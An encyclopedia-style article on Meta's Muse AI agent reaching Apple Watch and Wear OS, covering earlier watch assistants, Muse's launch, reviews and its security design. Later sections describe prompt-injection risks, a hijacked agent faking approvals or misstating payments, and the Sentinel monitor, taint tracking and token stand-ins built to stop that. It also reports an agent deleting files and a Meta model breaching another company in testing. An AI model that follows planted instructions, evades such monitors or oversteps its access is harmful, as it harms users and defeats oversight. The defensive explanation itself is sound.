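# Meta's Muse AI agent on Apple Watch and Wear OS

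## AI assistants on smartwatches before Muse

Muse is Meta's personal AI agent, which answers questions and carries out tasks such as sending an email or booking a trip. Meta launched it in the United States in September 2026 and extended it on 9 November 2026 to Apple Watch and to watches from Google, Samsung and other makers that run Google's Wear OS. According to MacRumors' *Meta's Muse AI Agent Comes to Apple Watch* (2026), an update to the iPhone app put the Muse character on the watch, where the user can text it, dictate to it or call it. EconoTimes' *Meta Extends Muse AI Agent to Smartwatches With Voice and Text Access* (2026) gives the same date and the same options for Wear OS.

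### Agents and chatbots

A chatbot answers questions and writes text, and the user does the rest. An agent is also built on a language model, but it can use other programs to open a web page, fill in a form or send a message. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), an Associated Press report, illustrates the difference with an email from a coworker.

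To answer an email with a chatbot, the user copies the text into the chatbot, asks for a reply, corrects any mistakes in the draft, pastes it into the email app and sends it. An agent with access to the mailbox can read the message, work out what the user would probably want to answer, and send the reply itself. The Associated Press used the word "theoretically" when describing this. That qualifier is reasonable, because working out what somebody wants to say is the step most likely to go wrong, and the user doesn't see the agent's draft unless the software pauses for approval.

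The difference between a chatbot and an agent matters more on a watch than on a computer. Copying text between apps is tedious on a phone and nearly impossible on a watch, so a chatbot's draft is of little use there. A user can give an agent a request in one spoken sentence, but checking what the agent is about to do still requires reading, which is hard on such a small screen.

### What an app on a watch can do

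Google's current watch, the Pixel Watch 5, comes in 41 and 45 mm cases, which leave room for a few lines of text. Apple and Google both provide on-screen keyboards, but a fingertip covers several keys at once, so dictating into the watch's microphone is usually quicker for anything longer than a word or two. A speaker can play an answer aloud or carry a call, which works better in a kitchen than on a train.

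Much of what people do on a watch starts with a notification. The phone passes an alert to the watch, the watch vibrates, and the wearer reads a line or two and perhaps presses a button such as "reply" or "dismiss". An app can also offer a complication, a small element on the watch face that shows information or opens the app when tapped. Wear OS adds tiles, full-screen cards that the wearer reaches by swiping. None of these features suits long sessions, since people raise a wrist for only a few seconds at a time.

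Companies want their assistants on watches because people wear them nearly all the time. *Wear OS 7 helps your smartwatch keep up with you* (Gore, 2026) cites Google's own figures: over half of the people who own a Wear OS watch put it on every day, and the most active tenth keep it on for more than 23 hours a day.

Early smartwatches connected to a phone over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, and used the phone's internet connection. Later watches added Wi-Fi, and some have their own mobile connection, usually for a monthly carrier fee. Apple tells Siri users that the watch must be online and that mobile charges may apply.

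A watch with its own connection may still need the phone, though, because its software can depend on the phone for other things. MacRumors' *Hands-On With watchOS 27* (2026) reported that Apple's newest assistant works on the watch only with a connected iPhone that supports Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for its AI features. The wearer does not have to carry the iPhone. One reader who commented on MacRumors' *Siri AI Comes to Apple Watch in watchOS 27 Beta 3* (2026) was impressed that the assistant worked while the phone was several rooms away.

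A request spoken into a watch may run on the watch itself, on the phone, or on a company's servers. The wearer often cannot tell which, and journalists have had trouble too. *Your Wear OS watch can now run Meta's Muse AI agent* (Mehta, 2026) described the watch as a control hub for tasks that run on the phone. Meta says that both the agent and the user's data are on a dedicated virtual machine, a software-made computer that runs on a larger physical one, the Associated Press reported in September. By that account, Mehta was right that the watch is a remote control, but the agent it controls runs on the virtual machine, not on the phone.

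### Siri on Apple Watch

Siri, Apple's voice assistant, has been on Apple Watch since the first model went on sale in April 2015. On the watch, it answered only in text until the Series 3 added spoken answers in 2017. The Series 3 was also the first Apple Watch to offer a cellular connection. Starting with the Series 9 in 2023, the watch could handle some simple requests without sending them to a server.

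Few people seem to have got much use out of the old Siri on the Apple Watch. T3's *How will Siri AI improve my Apple Watch?* (2026) called it an afterthought that could set a timer "but not much else". *Siri AI makes the Apple Watch finally feel like a wrist computer*, a hands-on account of the 2026 test software, reports using Siri mostly to set timers when both hands were full, and having trouble naming people who got good use out of it. These are reviewers' impressions, not usage data. Apple's guides list many other things the old Siri could do, including translation and unit conversion.

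Apple also left Apple Watch out of its first round of generative AI in 2024, when it redesigned Siri and introduced Apple Intelligence, according to 9to5Mac's *Top watchOS 27 features that will enhance your Apple Watch* (2026). On 8 June 2026, Apple (2026) announced Siri AI, a new version of the assistant that can hold a conversation, answer general questions from the web and draw on the user's personal information. Apple planned to bring it to products including Apple Watch, through watchOS 27, that year's version of the watch's operating system.

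Siri AI was missing from the first two test versions of watchOS 27 and arrived in the third, on 6 July. Zac Hall, who wrote 9to5Mac's *We need to talk about Siri AI for Apple Watch*, found it worse than the assistant it replaced for the next two months. It was slow and at times could not set an alarm or create a reminder, and he advised anyone timing food to take at least 30 seconds off the timer to allow for the delay. The Verge's testers had milder problems, according to eWeek's *Siri AI Lands in the watchOS 27 Public Beta*. For them, Siri AI handled reminders, follow-up questions and searches through personal information, but it sometimes answered slowly, needed careful wording or sent the user to the phone. Within a few days of the eighth test version's release, Hall thought the problems were gone, but a reader with an Apple Watch Ultra 2 replied that responses were still slow on the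 latest version.

Apple released watchOS 27 on 14 September 2026, but sources are unclear on whether it included Siri AI. AppleInsider's *watchOS 27 brings AI Siri and new health features* (2026) presented the new Siri as part of the release. Wareable's *Apple watchOS 27 is available now* (2026) listed it first among features "now live", but a few paragraphs earlier said it would arrive in beta (unfinished software open to the public) "later this year". The earlier statement closely matches what Apple had promised in June, so it may be left over from then. Apple's watch guide describes the feature in the present tense and labels it "Siri AI (Beta)". Most likely, owners of compatible devices could use the beta in English by the autumn.

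According to Wareable, the new assistant in watchOS 27 required an Apple Watch Series 9 or later, Ultra 2 or later, or SE 3, paired with an iPhone 15 Pro or a newer iPhone that supports Apple Intelligence. Someone with an older iPhone could install watchOS 27 on a suitable watch but would not get the assistant.

Users who had access to Siri AI could do more than set timers. Beebom's *Apple Announces watchOS 27 with Siri AI, New Health Features and More* (2026) gave the example of asking the watch for a driver's licence number or a detail from a saved note. The assistant could also take actions inside apps, such as sharing flight details with family or playing a song that a trainer had recommended. A separate Siri app kept past conversations, so a user could start one on the iPhone and continue it on the watch. eWeek found this syncing inconsistent in the July test version. Apple also suggested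 using the assistant for open-ended questions and brainstorming workout routines.

By the definition above, Siri AI was already partly an agent, because it could act, including on personal information. However, each task in these examples finishes within moments of the request. Meta claimed that Muse went further, and that a user could give it a goal and let it work independently, opening a browser, filling out forms and negotiating.

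### Google Assistant and Gemini on Wear OS

Android Wear, which Google later renamed Wear OS, launched in 2014, before Apple had a watch on sale, and took voice commands after the spoken trigger "OK Google". Google Assistant, the company's competitor to Siri, followed in early 2017. Samsung's watches used its own assistant, Bixby, for several years and got Google Assistant only in 2022.

In July 2025 Google replaced Google Assistant on watches with Gemini, its chatbot, which runs on the language models of the same name. According to 9to5Google (2025), the new app arrived as an update to the old one. The wearer could open it by saying "Hey Google", by holding down the side button, or from an icon, a tile or a complication, and its answers could include text and pictures as well as speech. People could phrase requests however they liked, and Gemini could also manage reminders and messages.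 The Decoder's *Google brings Gemini AI to Android smartwatches* reported that it could draw on Gmail, Calendar and Maps with the user's permission, and that it worked on watches with Wear OS 4 or later from Google, Samsung, OPPO, OnePlus and Xiaomi. This was a much wider range of hardware than Apple would support a year later.

Google's next step was to have Gemini carry out tasks for the user. Wear OS 7 began reaching Pixel Watches on 16 June 2026, and Gore promised that selected watches would get a set of features called Gemini Intelligence later in the year. One of them was multi-step app automation, in which Gemini works through a task across the screens of an app. Gore's examples were reserving a particular bike for a spin class and ordering "your usual" from a restaurant, both from the watch. This is fully agentic work, and it came closer to what Muse offers than anything else Apple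 or Google had announced for watches.

Gemini Intelligence was slow to reach watches. On 10 August, Kerns (2026) reported in *Gemini's Neural Expressive overlay is starting to show up* that a new visual design for Gemini was spreading to Samsung watches, but the Gemini Intelligence features were still to come. Ten days later, the Pixel Watch 5 went on sale with some of them. In an example from Google's *Pixel Watch 5* (2026), a relative texts to ask when the family dinner is. Gemini finds the entry in the calendar and offers the answer on the watch, and the wearer sends it by pinching finger and thumb together twice. In Google's *How Gemini Intelligence helps simplify your day*, a friend asks for pictures from a get-together, and the watch may suggest a reply with a link to Google Photos. Google called these Proactive Suggestions. They suit a small screen because the wearer only has to approve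 a short message that is already in view.

In September, *Pixel Watch 5 gets its first update* (Keverenge, 2026) pointed out that Proactive Suggestions worked only if the owner also had a Pixel 11, Google's newest phone.

The Pixel Watch 5 could also handle some requests without an internet connection, including starting a workout, setting a timer and turning on Do Not Disturb. Running these on the watch also made them faster, which helps when the user is holding up an arm to wait for a response. In Engadget's *Pixel Watch 5 hands-on*, a Google representative asked Gemini to set a timer while the reviewer asked Siri to do the same on an Apple Watch Series 11, and Gemini was marginally quicker. The comparison covered only one request, a Google representative operated the Pixel Watch, and the Apple Watch was the previous year's model.

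On 10 November, the day after Muse reached watches, Thirumalai (2026), in *Gemini Intelligence*, announced the features for more phones. Task automation, which orders food, hails rides and books tables across apps, was expanding to the United Kingdom, India and Japan, according to Newsroom America's *Gemini Intelligence Expands to Motorola and Pixel 10* (2026). The same summary said that Create My Widget, which builds a small information panel from a written description, would reach the Pixel Watch "in the next few weeks". Gore had promised that tool for watches in June, alongside multi-step automation. When Muse arrived, Wear OS owners could ask Gemini questions and have it search a mailbox or send a message, and those with the newest Google hardware could also accept its suggestions. Some of what Google had announced for the watch had not yet arrived.

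### Chatbots from other companies

Independent developers put chatbots on smartwatches well before Apple or Google did. In March 2023, about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the developer Hidde van der Ploeg released watchGPT, a paid Apple Watch app later renamed Petey. The user dictated or typed a question, the app sent it to OpenAI's model, and the answer came back as text to read or share. An independent app called Voice in a Can had also brought Amazon's assistant Alexa to Apple Watch in 2018.

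Apps like these start at a disadvantage to the built-in assistants. Siri responds when the wearer lifts a wrist and speaks, as does Gemini on the Pixel Watch 5. An outside app normally begins with a tap on an icon or a complication, which is awkward for someone carrying shopping. It also has no automatic access to the owner's mail, calendar or messages. Petey, for example, could explain what a capacitor does but not move a dentist's appointment. Muse on a watch is also an outside app and needs the same tap, but its users have already linked their accounts to the agent elsewhere, so the watch app can use those accounts.

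### Meta's earlier work for the wrist

Meta had been trying to get onto people's wrists for years, with its own hardware and with apps for other companies' watches.

Meta's first smartwatch never went on sale, and nearly everything public about it comes from press reports. The Information reported in February 2021 that Facebook, as Meta was then called, was building a smartwatch for messaging and health. That June, The Verge reported that the watch would have two cameras, a screen that the wearer could detach from the strap to take pictures, and a mobile connection so that it would not need a phone. The watch would have given the company a device that neither Apple nor Google controlled. Bloomberg reported in June 2022 that Meta had halted the project. According to Bloomberg, one difficulty was that the camera on the underside interfered with another planned feature, reading nerve signals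 at the wrist and turning them into commands.

That feature survived and became a product. Meta had bought CTRL-labs, a New York start-up that worked on such signals, in 2019. The technique, called surface electromyography, uses sensors on the skin to pick up the faint electrical activity of muscles, and software learns which patterns go with which finger movements. In September 2025 Meta began selling the Meta Ray-Ban Display, glasses with a small screen in one lens, for $799 including a wristband called the Neural Band. The wearer pinches finger and thumb to select something on the lens, swipes the thumb across the side of the index finger to scroll, and turns the wrist to change the volume. The band is a controller for the glasses rather than a watch, and has no screen.

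The Information reported in February 2026 that Meta had revived its plans for a watch, code-named Malibu 2, with health tracking and a built-in AI assistant, and meant to release it that year. The small wearable that Meta announced in 2026 was a different device, the Muse Charm, made for talking to Muse. The picture at the top of *AI on your wrist?* (Diaz, 2026) shows the Charm on a wrist strap, with a two-inch screen and a small avatar. Mehta still called it "upcoming" on 11 November, so Muse reached the wrist on Apple's and Google's platforms before it did on Meta's own.

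Meta's apps for other companies' watches have a less consistent record. Instagram was available on Apple Watch from 2015 to 2018. Messenger, Facebook's chat app, also arrived in 2015, but Meta withdrew the watch version at the end of May 2023. After that, Apple Watch owners could still see Messenger notifications on the watch but could no longer reply to them there.

Meta released WhatsApp for Wear OS in July 2023, and it could work without a phone on watches with their own mobile connection. The Apple Watch version followed in November 2025, ten years after the watch itself, and let people read full messages, send emoji reactions and record voice messages. Muse's users could message the agent in WhatsApp from September 2026, so some of them may have been able to reach it from a watch two months before Meta released its watch app.

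## Muse's launch and first weeks, September and October 2026

Meta developed Muse under the name Hatch, and employees had reportedly been using it internally since early 2026. In *Meta's Amusing Muse*, Siegler (2026) saw Muse as Meta's answer to OpenClaw, an agent that enthusiasts run on their own computers with a language model of their choice. OpenClaw was widely discussed in the technology industry by March, but Siegler doubted that ordinary people would buy a Mac mini to use as a server for it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, apparently made an offer to OpenClaw's founder, who joined OpenAI instead. Meta also tried to buy Manus, another agent company, but China blocked the deal. It is unclear whether any of Manus's work ended up in Muse.

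OpenClaw could also do damage. In a viral X post, Summer Yue, who works at Meta, wrote that an OpenClaw agent had deleted files from a Mac after getting access to Yue's email, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. An agent for the general public would have to be easier to set up than OpenClaw and less prone to accidents.

### The Muse Spark models

Muse needed a capable language model, which Meta lacked at the start of 2026. Critics had widely panned its last model, Llama 4, in April 2025. On 8 April 2026, Meta introduced Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, a research unit it had set up the year before and spent billions of dollars on. Fortune (2026) reported that Muse Spark was competitive with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on many tasks in Meta's published tests, but did not beat them on every task.

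The first Muse Spark fell short in coding and agentic work, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI. Hatch needed a model that was good at that work. Muse Spark could use outside tools and coordinate several agents, and it led some tests on health questions and on handling images along with text.

Muse Spark was also a closed model. Developers could use it only through Meta's own service, whereas anyone could download the Llama models. In a note on version 1.1, the software engineer Addy Osmani wrote that many people felt this as a loss, but that developers noticed the low price most. Running costs matter a great deal for a free agent because Meta has to pay for the computing. An agent may spend hours reading web pages in the background, while a chatbot works only when somebody asks it something.

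Muse Spark 1.3 came out on 2 September, six days before Muse. Meta kept the price the same and said the model was significantly better at coding and agentic tasks. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the improvements would help with personal agents that work around the clock. It also mentions a testing accident in which a contractor gave a Meta model internet access and the model breached another company. Wang said Meta had not yet had to pause any work over safety but had put more money into safety. Meta held back the "max reasoning" version of 1.3 for further safety tests.

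### The launch on 8 September

In August, before the launch, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay presenting a personal agent as a key next step for Meta. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* reports that he has also predicted that billions of people will have one within five years, and calls Muse the first product to make that claim testable. The test was limited at first because Meta offered Muse only to adults in the United States.

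Early on Tuesday, 8 September, Android Authority's *Meta wants you to trust its Muse AI with your calendar* (2026) relayed a report that Muse was in a closed test and that Meta would admit people gradually through a waitlist and invitation codes. Meta announced the product later that day. It began rolling Muse out on iPhones, Android phones and the website muse.ai, and promised a version for its AI glasses soon. Meta did not mention watches in the announcement.

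### What Muse does

Muse looks like a text conversation with a cartoon character. A reviewer for Android Authority described Meta's default character, Jolly, as a cross between a Teletubby and a Labubu doll. Users can rename the agent, as Siegler did when he called his Moneypenny, and can change its appearance and writing style. The avatar shows when the agent is busy, which would be useful on a watch.

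Meta already had a chatbot, Meta AI. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* described Muse as the more capable of the two, with its own apps and website. Albergotti (2026), in *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, compared Muse to a computer on Meta's servers that can control a person's email, calendar or health information on command. Programmers had been using ChatGPT and Claude Code in a similar way for some time, so Muse was new mostly in who could use it.

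Muse takes on both single errands, such as sending an email or booking a trip, and goals that may take weeks. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, the user describes a goal, and Muse helps make a plan that fits their time and resources, then starts work. It keeps working after the user closes the app and contacts them when something changes or when it needs approval, for instance before sending an email or buying something. Meta's examples include selling a car for more money, lowering a bill, and adjusting a training plan as the user's life changes.

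Work in the background also suits a watch, because the wearer can start a job and get an alert when it is done.

Muse also retains information between conversations. Meta said it could act on details someone had mentioned only once, such as a friend's dietary restrictions when sending dinner party invitations. Users can tell it to forget things. Muse also uses this memory to make unprompted suggestions, and it might turn a recipe video the user saved on Instagram into a shopping list.

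The app also has an "Ideas" tab that suggests things to ask for. Siegler thought this solved a real problem, because people may not know where to start with an app that can do almost anything. As far as he could tell, Meta updated the ideas based on his conversations and the services he had connected.

Those connections determine much of what Muse can do. A connector is a link to an outside service, and the user chooses how much access to give. With email, for example, Muse may be allowed only to read messages, or to send them as well. Siegler found connectors for these services:

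- Facebook, Instagram and Threads, through the user's Meta login
- Calendar, Contacts, Reminders, Health and Home on the iPhone
- Gmail and Google's calendar, contacts, documents and file storage
- Microsoft's Outlook

Apple's Messages was missing, and Siegler assumed that Apple did not want other companies to have access to it. He thought Meta could do without it because Meta owns WhatsApp and Messenger. People can also talk to Muse in WhatsApp without opening the Muse app.

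Some companies did not want Muse or other agents using their services. Amazon blocked Muse immediately, as Bode (2026) noted in *Meta's Latest AI Product Is A Terrifying And Hilarious Mess*, a hostile review of the whole idea. The restaurant booking service Resy had already made clear that it would delete the accounts of people who used automated agents. These restrictions seriously limit an agent that Meta advertised for shopping and reservations, and better models won't remove them.

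### Prices and availability

Muse is free up to a limit that Meta counts in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. At launch the free plan allowed 100 million tokens a week, according to PYMNTS's *Meta's Muse Can't Order a Pizza Without Help*, and users had to be at least 18 and in the United States. Two paid plans cost $20 and $100 a month. Radochia's Android Authority review, *I tried Meta Muse for a week* (2026), gave the limits as 500 million tokens a week for the $20 plan and 3 billion tokens for the $100 plan. If the second figure is also weekly, the $100 plan gives about 20% more tokens per dollar.

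An agent uses tokens quickly because it has to read web pages and emails as well as write replies. Even so, the free plan's launch limit of 100 million tokens a week seems to have been enough for ordinary use. Radochia had Muse collect news every couple of hours and search eBay twice a day, which used about 6% of his weekly allowance per day, or a little over 40% in a week. Under the free plan's launch limit, that is about 6 million tokens a day. Wang had told Axios that the vast majority of users could do what they needed for free, and that subscriptions would help cover the cost of computing for the heaviest users.

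As of early December 2026, Radochia's figures from 6 October are the best source for Muse's prices, and they show the same monthly prices as at launch. The restriction to adults in the United States also dates from September. A watch owner therefore had to qualify for the main service before using Muse.

Meta put no advertising in Muse. Wang said the company was exploring "commerce opportunities" as another source of income, but Axios' article does not describe them. Meta could, for example, charge shops a commission when Muse buys from them. Muse could already pay through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe, and Meta planned to add Shop Pay.

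This income would depend on people letting an agent do their shopping. Neil Saunders, a retail analyst at GlobalData, expected more people to hand over tedious jobs such as comparing deals across websites, but he did not go as far as calling Muse a tipping point, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*. The income would also depend on the cooperation of shops, and Amazon, the largest online store in the country, had refused.

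### The first tests

Two of the early reviewers found Muse easy to start using. In *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse*, Bell (2026) concluded after a few days of testing that there was very little to learn, and Radochia felt no need to watch a video on how to write instructions. Not everyone found it easy, and results varied by task.

Radochia's week-long test of Muse is the most detailed of the early ones. He set it up to find news online about subjects that interested him, and after a few messages back and forth it was sending him a varied list of articles. He also asked it to find good eBay deals on the old electronics he collects, including Palm organisers and Apple PowerBooks. Some of the first results were in bad condition, and others weren't quite what he was after. He then told Muse to include only items in excellent condition or still in the box, put the newest listings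 first, and leave out anything without a fixed "Buy It Now" price. After that the search worked perfectly and saved him about half an hour each evening.

In a third task, Muse searched Radochia's Gmail inbox for messages from companies that wanted him to review their products. It found an important one he had missed, and kept track of whether he had answered and what the companies wrote back. He did not describe letting Muse buy anything, and wrote that he still wasn't sure how comfortable he was with that.

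Refining a search like the one on eBay would be hard on a watch. But once the instructions are right, the search runs by itself, and a watch is enough to show an alert about a new listing.

The Verge tested Muse on shopping, email and travel planning. AInauten's *Meta's Muse AI works and creeps me out*, a summary of that test, concluded that the tasks mostly worked but that the drawback was how much personal information the assistant had gathered. Tom's Guide's *I used Meta Muse to automate 10 tasks* was more enthusiastic. Its reviewer tried jobs ranging from reminders to trip alerts and could hardly believe how well Muse handled them.

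PYMNTS, a news site that covers payments, had the worst results. It gave Muse three basic errands, and Muse struggled with all of them. The testers had to share login details through a secure link and connect one app after another, and then a checkout still didn't go through. They didn't blame the model's reasoning.

*First Impression of Muse*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, criticized how Muse presented its search results. Muse searched for places to stay and returned what the author called a wall of text. A user could accept Muse's suggestion without checking it, which the author doubted many people would do, or click through all the options and compare them, in which case opening the Airbnb app might be just as quick. Brian Chesky, who runs Airbnb, has long argued that travel booking needs pictures and more visual search. He has an obvious interest in people using Airbnb's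 own app, but his point is fair, and it applies even more to a watch.

These tests are too few and too informal to give a success rate. The jobs that reviewers described as going well were mostly searches, monitoring and reminders. If Muse gets one of these slightly wrong, the user might see a bad eBay listing and correct the instructions. The clearest failure came at a checkout, where Muse had to use another company's website and every step had to work. However, The Verge's shopping test seems to have gone reasonably well.

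### Downloads

Muse had a modest 83,000 downloads on iPhones in the United States by 11 September, enough for second place in the App Store's charts (Sunil, 2026, *Meta's Muse AI assistant tops 83,000 US iOS downloads after launch*). CBS News reported that it was first by 22 September, ahead of ChatGPT. These charts mostly reflect recent installs, so ChatGPT could rank second and still have far more users.

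The research firm Sensor Tower later estimated that Muse had passed 10 million downloads in the United States within 40 days of its launch, or by about 18 October. Only 11 other apps had done that. TechCrunch reported the estimate, and EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) relayed it along with figures on Muse's advertising. Muse accounted for an estimated 23% of Meta's own advertising spending in September and 39% in the first part of October. Over the same period, it rose from 73rd to 21st among American brands by number of ad impressions. Some of the downloads must have come from this advertising.

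Downloads do not measure use, because they include people who installed Muse but never gave it a task and leave out people who used only the website. Sensor Tower also put Muse's seven-day retention at 30%, which normally means the share of new users who open an app again a week after installing it. If that rate held for all 10.2 million downloads, roughly 3 million people would have come back after a week. This estimate doesn't show how many of them connected an email account or let Muse complete a purchase.

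In September, Siegler wondered whether Meta could keep people using a product he liked a great deal. A watch app might help Meta do that.

### The Muse Wonder models

In October Meta introduced two models designed for agents, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists preparing insurance claims, reviewing leases and developing software among their intended uses. The models accept text, images, video and sound, and answer in text.

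The changes most relevant to Muse concern long tasks. One, which Meta calls Active Memory, carries information between conversations and retrieves it when relevant. Muse already had memory at launch, but with more reliable memory, users have less to explain each time. This especially helps someone dictating into a watch, who would rather ask "any new PowerBooks?" than repeat all of Radochia's conditions.

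The other change, Active Focus, is meant to make the model try another method when one fails, recover from its mistakes and adapt to new information. The model should also ask when an instruction is unclear, and check with the user before doing anything important. Meta measured this with FocusBench, which tests whether a model keeps going as conditions change, and SWE-Marathon, a set of long software projects. The company reported leading results on tests of agents, memory and coding, and found that Wonder Full had improved on Muse Spark 1.3 by more than expected from the trend in earlier Spark models.

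More persistence could help with a failed checkout like the one PYMNTS ran into, but it wouldn't give Muse access to Amazon. A more persistent agent may also get around an obstacle in a way the user would not have wanted.

Meta trained the models not to share private information without permission, and described Muse Wonder as its "most aligned model to date", meaning the one that best follows its users' intentions and Meta's rules. It also acknowledged that the models can give inaccurate or biased answers, make mistakes in multi-step reasoning, and have trouble with spatial questions. Meta recommends that a person confirm actions that cannot be undone before the models take them.

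## How Muse carries out a request

Before the launch, Meta employees let Muse run unattended in their own inboxes and calendars, which "didn't always work out as planned", according to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026). Tarek Sheasha, a vice-president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, published the article on launch day. He writes that Meta designed the system on the assumption that somebody may be attacking the agent at any time.

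The user's app sends a request to a virtual machine in Meta's cloud that serves only that user. The agent on that machine decides what to do with the help of a language model that runs elsewhere, and it uses its tools inside a restricted area. A separate program called the Sentinel must approve any of the agent's actions that would affect the outside world before they take effect.

### A computer for each user

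Meta calls the virtual machine the Muse Secure VM. It runs Linux and holds the user's files, Muse's memory, and the passwords and access keys for connected services. Because Muse does its work on the VM, it can keep working after the user closes the app. The VM can also run scheduled jobs and several helper agents at once. The iPhone, Android and web apps connect directly to it over a secure link, and users have also been able to reach it through the watch apps since November.

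Meta gives each user a separate machine to keep one person's agent away from another person's data. This separation doesn't protect users from their own agent, so that protection requires other measures.

XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026), an article in Japanese, compared Meta's description of the machines with what two users found when they inspected theirs. Both reported two virtual processors and about 7.7 gigabytes of memory, similar to a basic laptop. One of them, Rohan Adwankar, also found about 100 gigabytes of persistent storage. Meta had not promised these amounts. During a system update, Adwankar saw Meta replace the whole VM and attach the old storage to the new one, so a user keeps only the storage.

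Users can view, edit and download the files and memories on the VM. *What is Meta Muse?* (2026), by eesel, a company that sells AI agents to businesses, quotes a Hacker News commenter who is no fan of Meta but found Muse "impressively transparent". The commenter could even open the agent's instruction files.

Muse's browser, which it uses for tasks like shopping and filling out forms, runs on a different virtual machine, and a go-between program connects the two. If a malicious web page broke into the browser, it would presumably land on a machine that doesn't hold the user's files. Muse can also operate apps on the user's own Mac, which is also outside the VM. Meta announced this feature on 23 September.

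### The container and the language model

Muse has two main parts, a harness and a language model. The harness is an ordinary program that keeps track of the task and runs the tools. The language model, which was Muse Spark at launch, chooses the next step. If someone asks when a parcel will arrive, the harness sends the question to the model, which might reply with an instruction to search the mailbox for the shop's name. The harness runs the search and sends the results back to the model. This repeats until the job is done or Muse needs something from the user.

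For common services, Meta built connectors with the companies that run them and wrote detailed instructions for Muse on how to use each one. If a service has no connector but has a public interface for other programs, Muse can write a connector itself. Otherwise it uses the browser.

The harness, the tools and the user's working files are in a container, a closed-off part of the VM with its own copy of the operating system's files. A program with full administrator rights inside the container has no special rights outside it. It can't inspect other programs on the VM or change the network settings, and Linux blocks some requests that programs can normally make to the operating system.

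Meta runs the agent in a container inside a virtual machine (VM) because it has to handle material from strangers. An email attachment or a web page might trick Muse into running a harmful program, and the container should keep that program away from the password store and the safety checks. But isolation can fail. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reported a flaw in the outer layer of isolation, around the VM itself.

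The language model needs far more computing power than the VM has. Adwankar found no graphics processor, the kind of chip that normally runs such models. Some data therefore has to leave the VM for the model to process. Sheasha describes this as "limited data", but if the user asks about an email, it must include at least part of the email. Some technical data about how the system is running also leaves the VM.

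Separate models and classifiers inspect the main model's input and output. The classifiers, which sort this material into roughly "suspicious" and "not suspicious", look for signs that someone is trying to redirect the agent and for what Meta calls frontier risk, the serious harm that a very capable model might help someone do. They run outside the container, so a compromised agent can't switch them off.

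### How Muse uses a password without seeing it

Meta keeps real passwords and access keys out of the container because anything the language model reads might end up in something it writes. If a password were in the agent's files, an attacker could try to manipulate the agent into revealing it, and training could not make that impossible.

When a user connects Gmail, Google issues an access token, a long string of characters that lets a program into the account without the password. *Meta just launched its most important product since WhatsApp and Instagram* (UncoverAlpha, 2026) explains that a program outside the container holds the real token, and the agent gets a stand-in. The agent puts the stand-in into its request to Gmail, and the real token replaces it as the request leaves the VM. Someone who tricked Muse into printing its access keys would get only stand-ins, which don't work anywhere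 else.

Website passwords need a different method because they have to go into a form on a page. The user's login details go straight into the secure store, and the system fills them in when Muse reaches the login page. The agent gets only a simplified outline of the page's text, buttons and fields, similar to what screen readers for blind people use. It can't run its own code on the page, so it can't use code to read the password back out of the form.

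1Password, a password manager, works similarly with Anthropic's Claude. Claude asks for access, the user approves, and 1Password fills in the login without showing it to Claude. At launch, Meta planned to add 1Password to Muse.

Muse's email connector has an extra filter that uses fixed rules and a classifier to remove messages containing login codes or password reset links before the agent sees them. Many websites send these by email, so anyone who can read a mailbox can often get into the owner's other accounts. With the filter in place, Muse may be unable to finish a login that needs an emailed code unless the user steps in.

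Hiding a password prevents its theft, but a misled agent could still use its stand-in token to send an embarrassing message through Gmail, which would accept the request as genuine. The Sentinel is responsible for preventing this kind of misuse.

### What the Sentinel checks

The Sentinel runs on the same VM as the agent but outside the container. It decides whether to allow each action that Muse proposes to take through a connector and each network request that would leave the VM.

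According to UncoverAlpha, the Sentinel checks a network request's type, its contents, the name and numerical address of its destination, and the exact page or function it is for. An innocent-looking name can point to an unexpected address, which attackers sometimes exploit to make a company's server contact internal machines that the attackers can't reach themselves. The Sentinel blocks such attempts, according to eesel.

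The Sentinel then allows the action, refuses it, or asks the user. It allows an action without asking if an existing permission covers it, whether the user granted that permission or it is built into the system. Permissions can be more specific than whether Muse may read or send email. Axios reported that the user can limit one to a single task, service, transaction or period of time.

Meta's executives wanted Muse to ask the user about sensitive actions but carry out low-risk ones without asking if the user had already authorised them. Asking about every action would be tiresome, and it might also be less safe. The executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small step can start approving by reflex.

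The system tracks whether each tool has read any of the user's personal data. A tool starts out "clean", and the Sentinel can let its low-risk requests through automatically. Once the tool reads personal data, the system marks it as "tainted" and sends its internet requests through the approval process. For example, a tool that looks up tomorrow's weather can work without interruption, but one that has just opened the user's bank statements can't contact an unfamiliar website unnoticed. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, applies the mark, so the agent can't remove it by claiming that it hasn't read anything.

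### Approval requests

When the Sentinel asks the user about an action, the action stops. The question appears in the Muse app as a prompt separate from the conversation, and the user's answer goes straight back to the Sentinel. David Singleton, a vice-president of engineering at Meta, said that the prompts bypass the model so that they can withstand attacks on it (Newman and Zeff, 2026, in a WIRED article reposted by the site Fast Feed).

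A separate prompt is more secure than a chat message because the agent can't write the question or forge the user's answer. The language model writes the agent's side of the chat, so an attacker who took control of the agent could make it describe a $400 payment as a $24 one, or report that the user had agreed to a payment they had never heard of.

The user still has to judge whether the action is a good idea. For example, the prompt might accurately show the address Muse is about to email, but the user has to notice if the address is wrong. Muse also keeps a full record of what it has done and what it plans to do, which can help the user find a mistake afterwards, though this is less useful if somebody has already read the email.

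### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose a user types, "Buy me a black strap for my 41 mm watch, under $30." The app sends the message to the user's VM. The harness passes it to the language model, and the classifiers inspect it on the way. The model then outputs an instruction to search some shops.

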